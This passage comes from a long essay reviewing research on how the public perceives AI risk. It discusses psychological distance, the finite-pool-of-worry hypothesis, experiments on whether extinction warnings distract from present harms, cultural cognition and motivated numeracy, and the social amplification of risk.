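Defenders of the theory blame Calderon and colleagues' methods. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* cites inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions, and reports a reanalysis and a new study that both found an effect of time. Inattention can't explain much, because excluding the 17% of participants who failed a comprehension check barely changed the results. The other complaints are harder to answer, and a small effect of time may well be real. Calderon and colleagues themselves estimated it at 0.12 after allowing for how positive the descriptions sounded.

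These failures cast doubt on the theory's explanation of why distance matters. They don't show that distance has no effect on worry, because neither Calderon and colleagues nor their critics were trying to measure that effect.

For AI, the explanation also risks being circular. Likelihood is one of the four kinds of distance, so when a campaigner says that the public ignores an AI catastrophe because it feels distant, this may only mean that people think it is improbable. That belief may be right or wrong, but calling it "distance" doesn't explain why anyone holds it. Human extinction can't be distant in space or happen only to strangers, so the only other kind of distance that could apply is time. Many of the Hungarian students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed did think the worst scenarios were a century or more away, but this could be a reason for their calm or just part of what they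 believed about AI.

### Is worry limited, or only attention?

Psychologists often credit the idea of a finite pool of worry to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who proposed in 1991 that people have limited emotional resources for coping with bad events. Elke Weber used the idea in 1997 to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, and later applied it to climate change. The 2008 recession seemed to support her view, because people became more doubtful about climate change as they began to worry about money.

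COVID-19 was a much better test because it gave almost everyone a serious new worry within a few weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was didn't change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% still thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% thought the opposite.

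People did talk less about climate change. Evensen and colleagues also counted tweets from the United Kingdom and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020. The added tweets about COVID-19 explain little of this drop, since they made up only 1.5% of the total and adding them to an otherwise unchanged stream of tweets would have lowered the climate share to about 0.143%. People must have turned away from the subject, perhaps partly because lockdown ended the big climate marches of 2019.

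*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) also found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. An earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reports that when a person became more worried about COVID-19, their worry about climate change tended to rise too, so fear of one danger may spread to others.

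The hypothesis that worries compete could still be right. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 climate change had become a permanent worry for many British people, which it hadn't been in 2008. If they are right, a newer worry such as AI could be easier to displace.

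Limited attention would explain why most Americans tell Quinnipiac they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, while hardly any mention AI to Gallup. Limited worry fits the polls less well, because concern about AI rose by 15 points over five years that also included a war and much anxiety about the economy. We can't tell, though, whether it would have risen faster in quieter times.

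### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harm?

Critics of the existential-risk debate often say that it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as spreading misinformation or treating some groups unfairly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

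Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with a short opening text, and the fourth read nothing. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

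Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with reading nothing. The P value is the probability of a result at least that far from zero if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for testing many hypotheses at once.

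| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
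| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If thinking about extinction distracted people from present harms, the last seven changes should be negative, but only one is. That drop, 0.42, is larger than most of the other effects, and its P value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the third experiment, designed partly to check such results, had more people and found a small rise. The average of the two results, weighted by sample size, is a drop of about 0.09 on a ten-point scale. The clearest effect on views of immediate risks was the rise in the first experiment, which fits the finding that worry about COVID-19 was associated with more worry about climate change.

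Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause it.

The experiments are good evidence against a finite pool of worry about AI, at least over a few minutes. They provide much less evidence about attention. Participants could give every risk a high rating, since a 9 for misinformation didn't limit the rating they could give extinction. But a newspaper has one front page, and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings. An editor who runs five stories about extinction might drop five about biased hiring software, which readers would then never see. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read one set of headlines on one occasion, so the experiments couldn't detect this, or the effect of reading such headlines every week for three years.

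*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that the experiments count against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals, but leaves open whether it changes how institutions set agendas, award funding and choose what to regulate. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself claims only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

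Any argument that talk of extinction distracts institutions has to account for the effect of ChatGPT. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that such talk distracts people by driving hype and investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction. The talk and the investment could therefore have grown together without the first causing the second. Even if the talk did drive investment, more investment wouldn't necessarily mean less effort to deal with present harms.

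### Which warnings make people want to act?

Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They are campaigners themselves. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which has surveyed people in five countries to find those most receptive to messages about AI risk. The four believe the danger of extinction is real, and they hope public anger about everyday harms will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that would also help prevent a catastrophe.

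In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, with each message appearing three or four times on average, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

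This method can only rank messages against each other. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people eager to write to their representatives, or if none had any effect. The results therefore don't contradict Hoes and Gilardi's, because a warning about extinction can make people more worried and still be chosen less often than a warning about their jobs. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what campaigners could say. Mental health scored badly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average would have been zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often.

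Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction warnings are weak. The first is that people avoid reminders of death. This idea draws on *terror management theory*, which holds that such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and existing worldview. They even suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message of existential risk. That is hard to reconcile with the polls, in which nearly everyone answers questions about human survival and most say they are concerned.

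The theory that people recoil from reminders of death also fits poorly with the paper's other evidence. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they outperformed inequality and mental health. The paper's main example of a story that captured public interest is the suicide of a 16-year-old, which news reports linked to a chatbot. When the story was in the news in August 2025, Google searches about AI and suicide jumped, and so did searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero. If people recoiled from death as strongly as the theory requires, they should have avoided that story too.

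The second reason is *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every year becomes 1,024 times as large in ten years. Someone who expects it to grow by the first year's amount every year will expect it to become only 11 times as large. Experiments have found this error even in highly educated people, and it might help explain why forecasters underestimated recent progress in AI. But it makes people too calm about extinction only if AI's abilities keep growing exponentially and the danger grows with them. Narayanan and Kapoor understand exponential growth and reject that forecast for other reasons.

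The third reason is the *self-reference effect*, the tendency to remember information better when we connect it with ourselves. A parent can picture a child confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This explanation fits the results best, though the original finding is about memory, and people may remember a message without acting on it.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all this from research on other subjects and didn't test any of the three explanations on AI. The message test shows which warnings people preferred, but they might have preferred the ones about jobs because they found them easier to believe.

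### Is it a mistake to put nearby harms first?

Someone who cares more about job losses than about extinction may have good reason to, since there is much more evidence that AI can put people out of work than that it can destroy humanity. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones and would have about as much impact. Given those beliefs, they were right to be more concerned about the immediate risks.

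The belief about impact is the hardest to defend, because biased software seems unlikely to matter as much as the end of humanity. Scope insensitivity may partly explain this belief. The ten-point scale probably contributes too, since someone who gives misinformation an 8 can't rate extinction a million times worse.

*Big bang, low bar* defends attention to distant dangers against a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As the title suggests, the larger a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be to deserve attention. This is a good reply to people who dismiss extinction only because it is hypothetical, but it isn't enough to decide what to do first.

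Priorities also depend on what would work. Suppose a regulator has time for only one project. A rule on medical software would prevent 100 deaths, and a research programme would reduce the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. In a world of 8 billion people, the programme would prevent 80 expected deaths, so the regulator should choose the rule, even if extinction is by far the greater danger. If the programme were ten times as effective, it would be the better choice. Few people could estimate either figure, and it isn't obviously irrational to concentrate on problems that somebody knows how to fix.

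Timing can justify the same preference. It makes sense to leave a distant problem until later if we are likely to know more by then and the solution will work just as well. That reasoning fails if the solution has to be in place before the problem arrives, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe it does for controlling a superintelligence.

Researchers could test whether distance itself biases people by describing the same AI disaster to everyone, with the same probability, death toll and chance of prevention, but telling half of them that the danger falls in the next five years and the other half that it falls 30 years from now. They would also have to tell both groups that precautions must start today, so that nobody could reasonably decide to wait. If the 30-year group still cared much less, distance would be a plausible explanation, although some of them might think they owe less to people who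 haven't been born yet.

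## Do people take their view of AI risk from their group?

Optimism bias and psychological distance are supposed to affect almost everyone, so they can't easily explain why some social groups fear a technology that others welcome. *Cultural cognition*, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group, is meant to explain this difference. The idea's best-known advocate is Dan Kahan, the legal scholar who criticised Sunstein's treatment of dread.

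### Two scales of values

Kahan and his colleagues measure values on two scales. The first, from *hierarchy* to *egalitarianism*, measures whether people prefer a society with clear ranks and authority or one in which everyone has equal standing. The second, from *individualism* to *communitarianism*, measures whether they put the individual or the community first. The researchers then split people at the middle of each scale.

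Kahan and Rejeski (2009) explain in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* that people find it easier to believe that behaviour they admire is good for society than that it is harmful. Individualists admire commerce, so they tend to doubt that a product is dangerous, because the government may restrict it if it is. Egalitarians blame commerce for inequality and accept the same danger more readily.

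Kahan thinks people also share a group's beliefs to protect their standing in it, which he calls *identity-protective cognition*. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but the person may lose friends over it. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan et al., 2017) argues that it can therefore be rational for an individual to interpret evidence in the group's favour, even though everyone is worse off when whole groups do it. The group needn't be a political party. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, his research group at Yale, Kahan doubts that many people define themselves by ideology, but he thinks political outlook is a decent guide to the ties that do matter to them.

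### Experiments on a technology few people knew

The closest precedent for AI is a set of experiments on nanotechnology, which is the making of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. In the first experiment, in December 2006, 81% of the Americans surveyed had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 89% had an opinion about whether its benefits outweighed its risks. About 1,500 people gave their opinion straight away. Another 350 first read one paragraph about possible benefits, such as cheaper energy, and one about possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles.

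The information didn't change the overall average, but it shifted the views of people with different values in opposite directions. The table gives average scores on a four-point scale, where a higher score means a more favourable view.

| Group | No information | After reading both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
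| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |

These shifts are small. Individualists and communitarians ended up 0.19 points apart, and the increase in the gap between hierarchs and egalitarians was statistically significant only by a lenient standard (a one-sided test with a threshold of 0.10). In a second experiment in 2007, about 400 people read short arguments for and against suspending nanotechnology, and another 400 read none. Individualists again became less worried and communitarians more worried, by a combined 0.22 points on a six-point scale. Hierarchs and egalitarians did not move apart significantly.

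General fearfulness predicted opinion much better than values did. Among people who read the arguments, worry about global warming and nuclear power had a semi-partial correlation of 0.266 with worry about nanotechnology. Squared, that is about 7% of the variation in opinion, beyond what the other factors in the model explained. Each value scale explained about 0.2% in the same way. Values may have shaped people's fear of global warming, in which case the model understates the influence of values. But the result resembles Rafe and colleagues' finding that people alarmed by AI worry more about local driving, which has no obvious connection with equality or free markets.

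### Does it matter who gives the warning?

The messenger seems to have more influence than the message. In the second half of the 2007 experiment, another 800 people read the same arguments, now attributed to invented policy experts at major universities. Each expert had a photograph and a list of book titles. One had written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, another *People Before Profit!*

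When an egalitarian expert called for a suspension and a hierarchical one opposed it, egalitarian and hierarchical participants moved further apart than they had without named experts. When each expert made the other's argument, the two groups swapped positions, and egalitarians became more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchs. When participants were equally likely to see either kind of expert on either side, the division almost disappeared. Since the researchers assigned the experts at random, participants' earlier opinions of nanotechnology can't account for these differences.

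A third experiment, with 1,600 people in April 2008, varied which use of nanotechnology it mentioned. Mentioning consumer goods divided people along the usual lines. Mentioning that governments could use it to monitor pollution removed the difference between white male hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians, but didn't significantly reverse it. Kahan and Rejeski had hoped that everyone would like the idea of companies making money by cleaning up the environment, but it didn't bring the groups together. Describing nanotechnology as a defence against arsenic in water or biological weapons made people more worried about nanotechnology itself, apparently because their anxiety about those threats spread to it. If AI is similar, a company that promises its AI will protect people from engineered pandemics may make the AI seem more frightening.

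Kahan and Rejeski admit that they used laboratory conditions and fictional experts. Outside the laboratory, people rarely see an entire debate with the usual sides reversed.

### Are better reasoners more partisan?

If people misjudge risks because they reason badly, those who are good with numbers should disagree less. Kahan expected the opposite, because skilled reasoners are better equipped to defend their group's position. He and his colleagues tested this with a puzzle about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of this kind of puzzle, with invented figures:

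| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and in 84% of those without it (107 of 128), so the cities with gun control did better. Many people mistakenly compare the counts instead of the proportions. They notice that 223 is larger than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime.

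Some participants saw the table with its column headings reversed, which made the opposite answer correct. Others saw the same kind of table about a skin cream. Overall, 59% got the answer wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57% read the gun table correctly.

In the model in Kahan's paper, partisans with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the data supported their side than if the data contradicted it. Among partisans with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points. Highly numerate people seemed to work through the table when the easy answer was unwelcome and to stop early when it suited them. But the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points.

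Kahan and his colleagues linked this *motivated numeracy* to surveys in which the people who understood science best were the most divided over climate change and nuclear power. These findings suggest that better education would not settle arguments about risk.

### The replication record

Most attempts to repeat the numeracy result have failed. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people favoured answers that suited their views, but not that numerate people did so more. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, put a similar problem about immigration to 746 people in Western Europe, using Kahan's two value scales. They say they reproduced the effect, but they did not find the extra polarisation among highly numerate people that made the original result famous.

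The evidence on climate change is also mixed. An Australian team replicated motivated numeracy with climate data. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, participants judged invented studies in line with their existing attitudes. More numerate people were better at telling the studies' results apart, but the data were inconclusive about whether numeracy changed how strongly people favoured their own side.

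Kahan argued in a reply to Ballarini and Sloman that many of these studies were far too small, or differed too much from his in design and sample, to count as failed replications (*Failure of failure to replicate*, 2018). Highly numerate people with strong political views are uncommon, so a small sample contains few of them. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017) published a guest post that examined whether Ballarini and Sloman's experiment was a convincing replication.

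Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) answered this reasonable objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They tested 2,355 Americans from a probability panel, about twice the original sample. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each person saw a table about one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

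People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, and this advantage was the same at every level of numeracy. More numerate people were more accurate whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the original subject, the advantage was smaller among the more numerate half (2 points) than among the less numerate half (19 points), but with fewer than 500 people per topic, this difference could be due to chance.

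Stagnaro and colleagues list ten earlier replications, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. The claim that clever people are the most partisan is therefore doubtful. The simpler claim that people favour their own side's conclusions has held up better, though the effect is smaller than Kahan first reported.

### Loyalty or different starting points?

Even that simpler finding may not involve loyalty. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand criticise experiments in which two groups read about studies that use identical methods but reach either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. If each group rates a study more highly when the conclusion is welcome, researchers usually infer that people are reasoning towards the answer they want. But the groups also start with different beliefs, which can produce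 the same pattern.

Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that a certain AI system is dangerous, and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. Both read a study that says it is dangerous. Each initially thinks the study is as likely to be good as bad. A good study gives the right answer 90% of the time, while a bad one is no better than a coin toss. Before reading the result, Ann would expect a good study to report danger with a probability of

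0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and a bad one with a probability of 0.5. After reading it, she should put the chance that the study is good at 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5), or about 60%. For Bob, a good study would report danger with a probability of only 0.26, so he should put the chance at 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5), or about 34%. Ann and Bob disagree about the quality of the same study, although both want only the truth.

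Ann and Bob both become more worried, to about 90% and 37%, whereas groups in the nanotechnology experiments moved in opposite directions. But those participants read a case for each side. Individualists who had usually found warnings about industry exaggerated could sincerely give more weight to the benefits, while communitarians with the opposite experience could give more weight to the risks.

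Kahan's own data hint that expectations matter. Whatever their politics, people were 26 percentage points more likely to solve the gun puzzle when the correct answer was that crime had increased. He and his colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people on both sides expected a gun ban not to work.

A defender of Kahan can answer that group loyalty may have produced the different starting beliefs, but an experiment that begins after people have formed their beliefs can't show this. Stagnaro and colleagues, two of whom had helped make the objection about prior beliefs, provide better support. When they adjusted for what people already believed about the policy, the political advantage fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. They accept this as evidence for some kind of motivated processing. Some of the remaining advantage could also come from guessing, since a person who can't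 work out a table may give the answer that people on their side usually give.

### Is AI dividing people in the same way?

Americans agree too widely on AI regulation for the parties to differ much. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, only 9% of Americans opposed independent safety standards for AI companies. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample and every opponent were a Republican, still only 30% of Republicans would be opposed (9 ÷ 30). The same arithmetic applies to Democrats. Consistent with this, large majorities of both parties in that month's AP-NORC poll wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

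The parties could be more divided on the question about human survival. A quarter of respondents were not so concerned or not concerned at all. If all of them belonged to a party with 30% of the sample, 83% of that party would be unconcerned. They almost certainly don't all belong to one party, but the national figure doesn't rule out a large gap between parties.

National figures also can't show whether the parties have moved apart since politicians began taking sides. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September 2026. But the total would also stay the same if one party became 10 points more pessimistic and the other, equal in size, became 10 points less pessimistic. To detect polarisation, pollsters need to compare each party's answers to the same question over time.

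Brewer and colleagues noted that American opinion on AI already varied along political lines in surveys from 2018 and 2019. But the direction of the difference fits poorly with cultural cognition. Palm and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Castelo and Ward in which conservatives distrusted AI more than liberals did and were more averse to adopting it. If conservatives saw AI as they tend to see other industrial technologies, they should have been more relaxed about it than liberals.

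If the theory can explain conservative fear of AI as easily as conservative calm, neither is good evidence for it. A supporter could explain the fear by saying that conservatives see AI as a threat to traditional ways of life, or as the product of companies whose values they dislike, and either might be true. Anyone testing the theory on AI should measure hierarchy and individualism separately and predict the direction of their effects in advance, because a conservative may value both free enterprise and an established social order, and one could reduce their fear of AI while the other increases it.

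Trust in scientists may also help explain the difference. Palm and colleagues cite research by Yang and others, which found that conservatives trusted scientists less and that the link between trust and support for AI varied with ideology. This is consistent with the nanotechnology experiment, in which messengers influenced people's views. It also suggests that a warning signed mainly by famous AI scientists might persuade some groups more than others.

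Religion is another source of shared values, and the evidence on it is also mixed. In a study of Polish university students cited by Palm and colleagues, those with strong religious beliefs seemed more prone to fear AI, but another study they cite found that thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations. Dreksler and colleagues report more positive views of AI in China and India, but such national differences are also hard to interpret, because people in one country share news, employers and a government as well as values.

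The nanotechnology research also gives reason to doubt a popular remedy for fear of AI, letting people get used to it. Palm and colleagues cite several studies in which people with more knowledge or experience of AI were more favourable to it. The pattern was similar for nanotechnology, where 83% of people who said they knew a lot about it thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of those who knew little or nothing. But giving information to newcomers didn't make them more favourable on average. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* concludes that people who already liked technology had been more likely to learn about nanotechnology. The same self-selection could explain why enthusiastic chatbot users are relaxed about AI.

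Repeating the messenger experiment with AI would be a direct test. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines changed what people read about AI, but not who gave the warning. Researchers could take a single warning about losing control of AI, or a single reassurance, and attribute it at random to a business leader, a trade unionist, a pastor or an environmental campaigner. If values guide opinion through trust, people should move towards the view of whichever speaker shares their values.

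### When following the group makes sense

Most people can't check the evidence on AI risk for themselves. They can't examine an AI company's safety tests, and many couldn't interpret them if they could. Kahan makes the same point about science in general. Everyone relies on far more science than they could understand at an expert's level, so they have to work out who knows what. People often find this easiest with those who share their outlook.

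Suppose Carla hears two experts, only one of whom shares her values, contradict each other about whether an AI system is safe. In her experience, experts who share her values are right 70% of the time, and others are right 50% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that the expert who shares her values is right and the other is wrong is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. The chance of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. Since exactly one of them must be right, she should be 70% confident in the expert who shares her values (35 ÷ 50). Someone with the opposite experience should be 70% confident in the other expert. The two people would then disagree along group lines even if neither cared what their friends think.

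This reasoning is only as good as Carla's evidence about the experts. She may have learned whom to trust from predictions about taxes or vaccines, and being right about those doesn't qualify anyone to assess AI. She may also remember her own side's successes better than its failures. If 20 people she trusts all got their opinion from the same podcast, they count as one source.

Cultural cognition is a real alternative to the bias explanations in one respect. A bias such as scope insensitivity is supposed to push people in general away from the right answer, whereas cultural cognition predicts which groups will disagree but not which of them is mistaken. Kahan even denies that it is a failure of rationality. But people can use it to dismiss an opponent, just as they can use bias. Telling a woman that she fears AI only because her friends do doesn't show that she is wrong, since her friends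 may have examined the evidence carefully. The theory is also better at explaining how a belief spreads through a group than why the first members adopted it.

Researchers could separate loyalty from trust by asking some people for their view of AI risk in private and telling others that their friends will see the answer. If people moved towards their group's position only when they expected friends to see their answer, they would be protecting their standing, or at least pretending to agree. Researchers could test trust by telling people that their favourite expert has a poor forecasting record. Anyone who relied on that expert for accuracy should then become less confident.

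## Do media and institutions amplify or dampen concern about AI?

Hardly anyone has seen an AI system escape human control. People learn about such dangers from journalists, companies, campaigners, politicians and friends, any of whom can make a danger sound larger or smaller. Researchers call this the *social amplification of risk*. The term also covers reductions in public concern, which they call *attenuation*.

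### From an event to a public reaction

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, wanted to explain why accidents that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public concern. Their team included Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists who had studied dread. They use the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania as an example, and it fits each step of their framework:

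1. *An event happens.* The plant released some radioactivity, which Kasperson and colleagues thought was unlikely to kill anyone.
2. *People read signals in it.* A train crash can kill many people without worrying the rest of the public, because everyone understands trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that nobody fully controls it and that worse may follow.
3. *"Stations" pass the signals on.* These include scientists, government agencies, news media, activists and friends. Each one drops some information and may add an interpretation of its own. At Three Mile Island, a report that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days increased fear around the world.
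4. *The public responds.* People interpret the news through heuristics, their values and their friends' opinions. They then ignore the danger, put up with it or demand action.
5. *The response has further effects.* The accident devastated the company that ran the plant, led to stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power. People react to these effects too, so the process can start again.

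The response can increase the original danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest stages of operation. The response can also hurt bystanders. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. An AI company could similarly be hurt by the response to a competitor's accident.

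### Dangers that get too little attention

Kasperson and colleagues also list serious, well-documented hazards that drew little public interest, such as smoking, driving without seat belts and indoor radon. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. Since Three Mile Island also involved radioactivity, fear of radiation alone can't explain why people reacted so differently to the two. The framework suggests that radon drew less concern partly because it causes no accident for journalists to report, there is no company to blame for it, and its victims die one at a time, years after breathing it in.

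An institution can also understate a danger before the public hears of it. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) acted on ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency knew that leaded petrol was another significant source of exposure because it released the chemical into the air. But it concentrated on food and groundwater because Americans were then very worried about contamination of both. Politicians, journalists and the public therefore heard about the cancer risk from food and water, but not from air.

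Some attenuation, or dampening of concern, is necessary because nobody could cope with worrying about every hazard. But attenuation is easy to overlook because a neglected danger produces few headlines or protests to study. Even Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, mentions it only in brackets when introducing the idea of social amplification.

Opinion polls can dampen concern about AI too. In August 2026 Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 Americans about the country's most important problem. The results list 14 problems, but not AI. Anyone who thought AI was the biggest problem would have been counted under "Other" (7% of respondents), or perhaps under jobs. A politician reading the results would see no sign that anyone cared about AI.

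### How a belief can feed on itself

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an *availability cascade*, in which talk about a danger makes it come to mind more easily and seem more plausible, so more people talk about it. Kuran and Sunstein attribute this to two motives. People who know little about a subject adopt the beliefs that others seem to hold (an *informational cascade*), and people say what will win them approval, whatever they privately think (a *reputational cascade*).

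An informational cascade can mislead people who reason correctly. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and people give their opinions one after another. Each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and follows it when the other evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two people both say "dangerous", the third should agree even if her own clue suggests the system is safe, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so even a thousand matching opinions provide no more evidence than the first two. If the first two disagree, their clues cancel out and the process starts again.

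If each person has a 0.3 chance of being wrong, the chance that both people in a pair are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, and the chance that both are right is 0.49. The group's chance of settling on the wrong answer is therefore 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. If 1,000 people voted without hearing each other, the majority would almost certainly be right. The calculation is the same whether the wrong answer is unwarranted alarm or unwarranted calm.

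Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old canal that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978, after frightening stories in the local newspaper, a resident, Lois Gibbs, began organising protests. To stay in the news, she and her neighbours once took a child's and an adult's coffin to the state capitol. The authorities agreed to move 239 families that year and 700 more in 1980, when Congress also passed a $1.6 billion law to clean up toxic waste. According to Kuran and Sunstein, later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents, and nobody has proved that the waste posed a significant risk. Alarming studies received wide coverage before scientists discredited them, while a panel that endorsed none of the reports of serious illness had little influence.

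Kuran and Sunstein call people like Gibbs *availability entrepreneurs*. They accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and point out that companies run them too, for example by publicising huge damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits. They also admit that their vivid opening story exploits readers' reliance on availability. One memorable case like Love Canal can illustrate how a cascade might work, but not how often cascades mislead people.

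In *Availability Cascades*, the technology investor Marc Andreessen calls the theory the most important idea he has encountered in 20 years. He introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians frighten the public with "hobgoblins", most of them imaginary. But true beliefs can also spread in the way the theory describes.

### Amplified compared with what?

Calling concern "amplified" seems to require knowing how much concern would be right. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk for society to distort, and they think public concern can even correct a technical assessment that leaves out harms such as lost trust. Yet they call some events minor because technical experts do, which makes the experts' view the baseline. That baseline may be good enough for radon, but experts on AI disagree so much that the same news coverage could amplify concern by one expert's standard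 and dampen it by another's.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the message a station receives with the one it passes on. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment by Moussaïd and others that did this with a message about a controversial topic, sent along a chain of people. As people passed the message on, they changed it and amplified the risk.

News reports sometimes overstate what AI polls found and sometimes understate it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) summarises a Politico poll as showing that most Americans believe AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. People can believe that without being terrified, just as most people who think a nuclear war could destroy humanity aren't terrified every day. *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (Bloomberg, 2026) made a change look smaller than it was.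 The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good had risen from 44% to 55%, which is 11 percentage points, or 25%, but Bloomberg called it "an 11% increase". Taken literally, that would put the earlier figure at about 49.5% and make the rise look half as large as it was.

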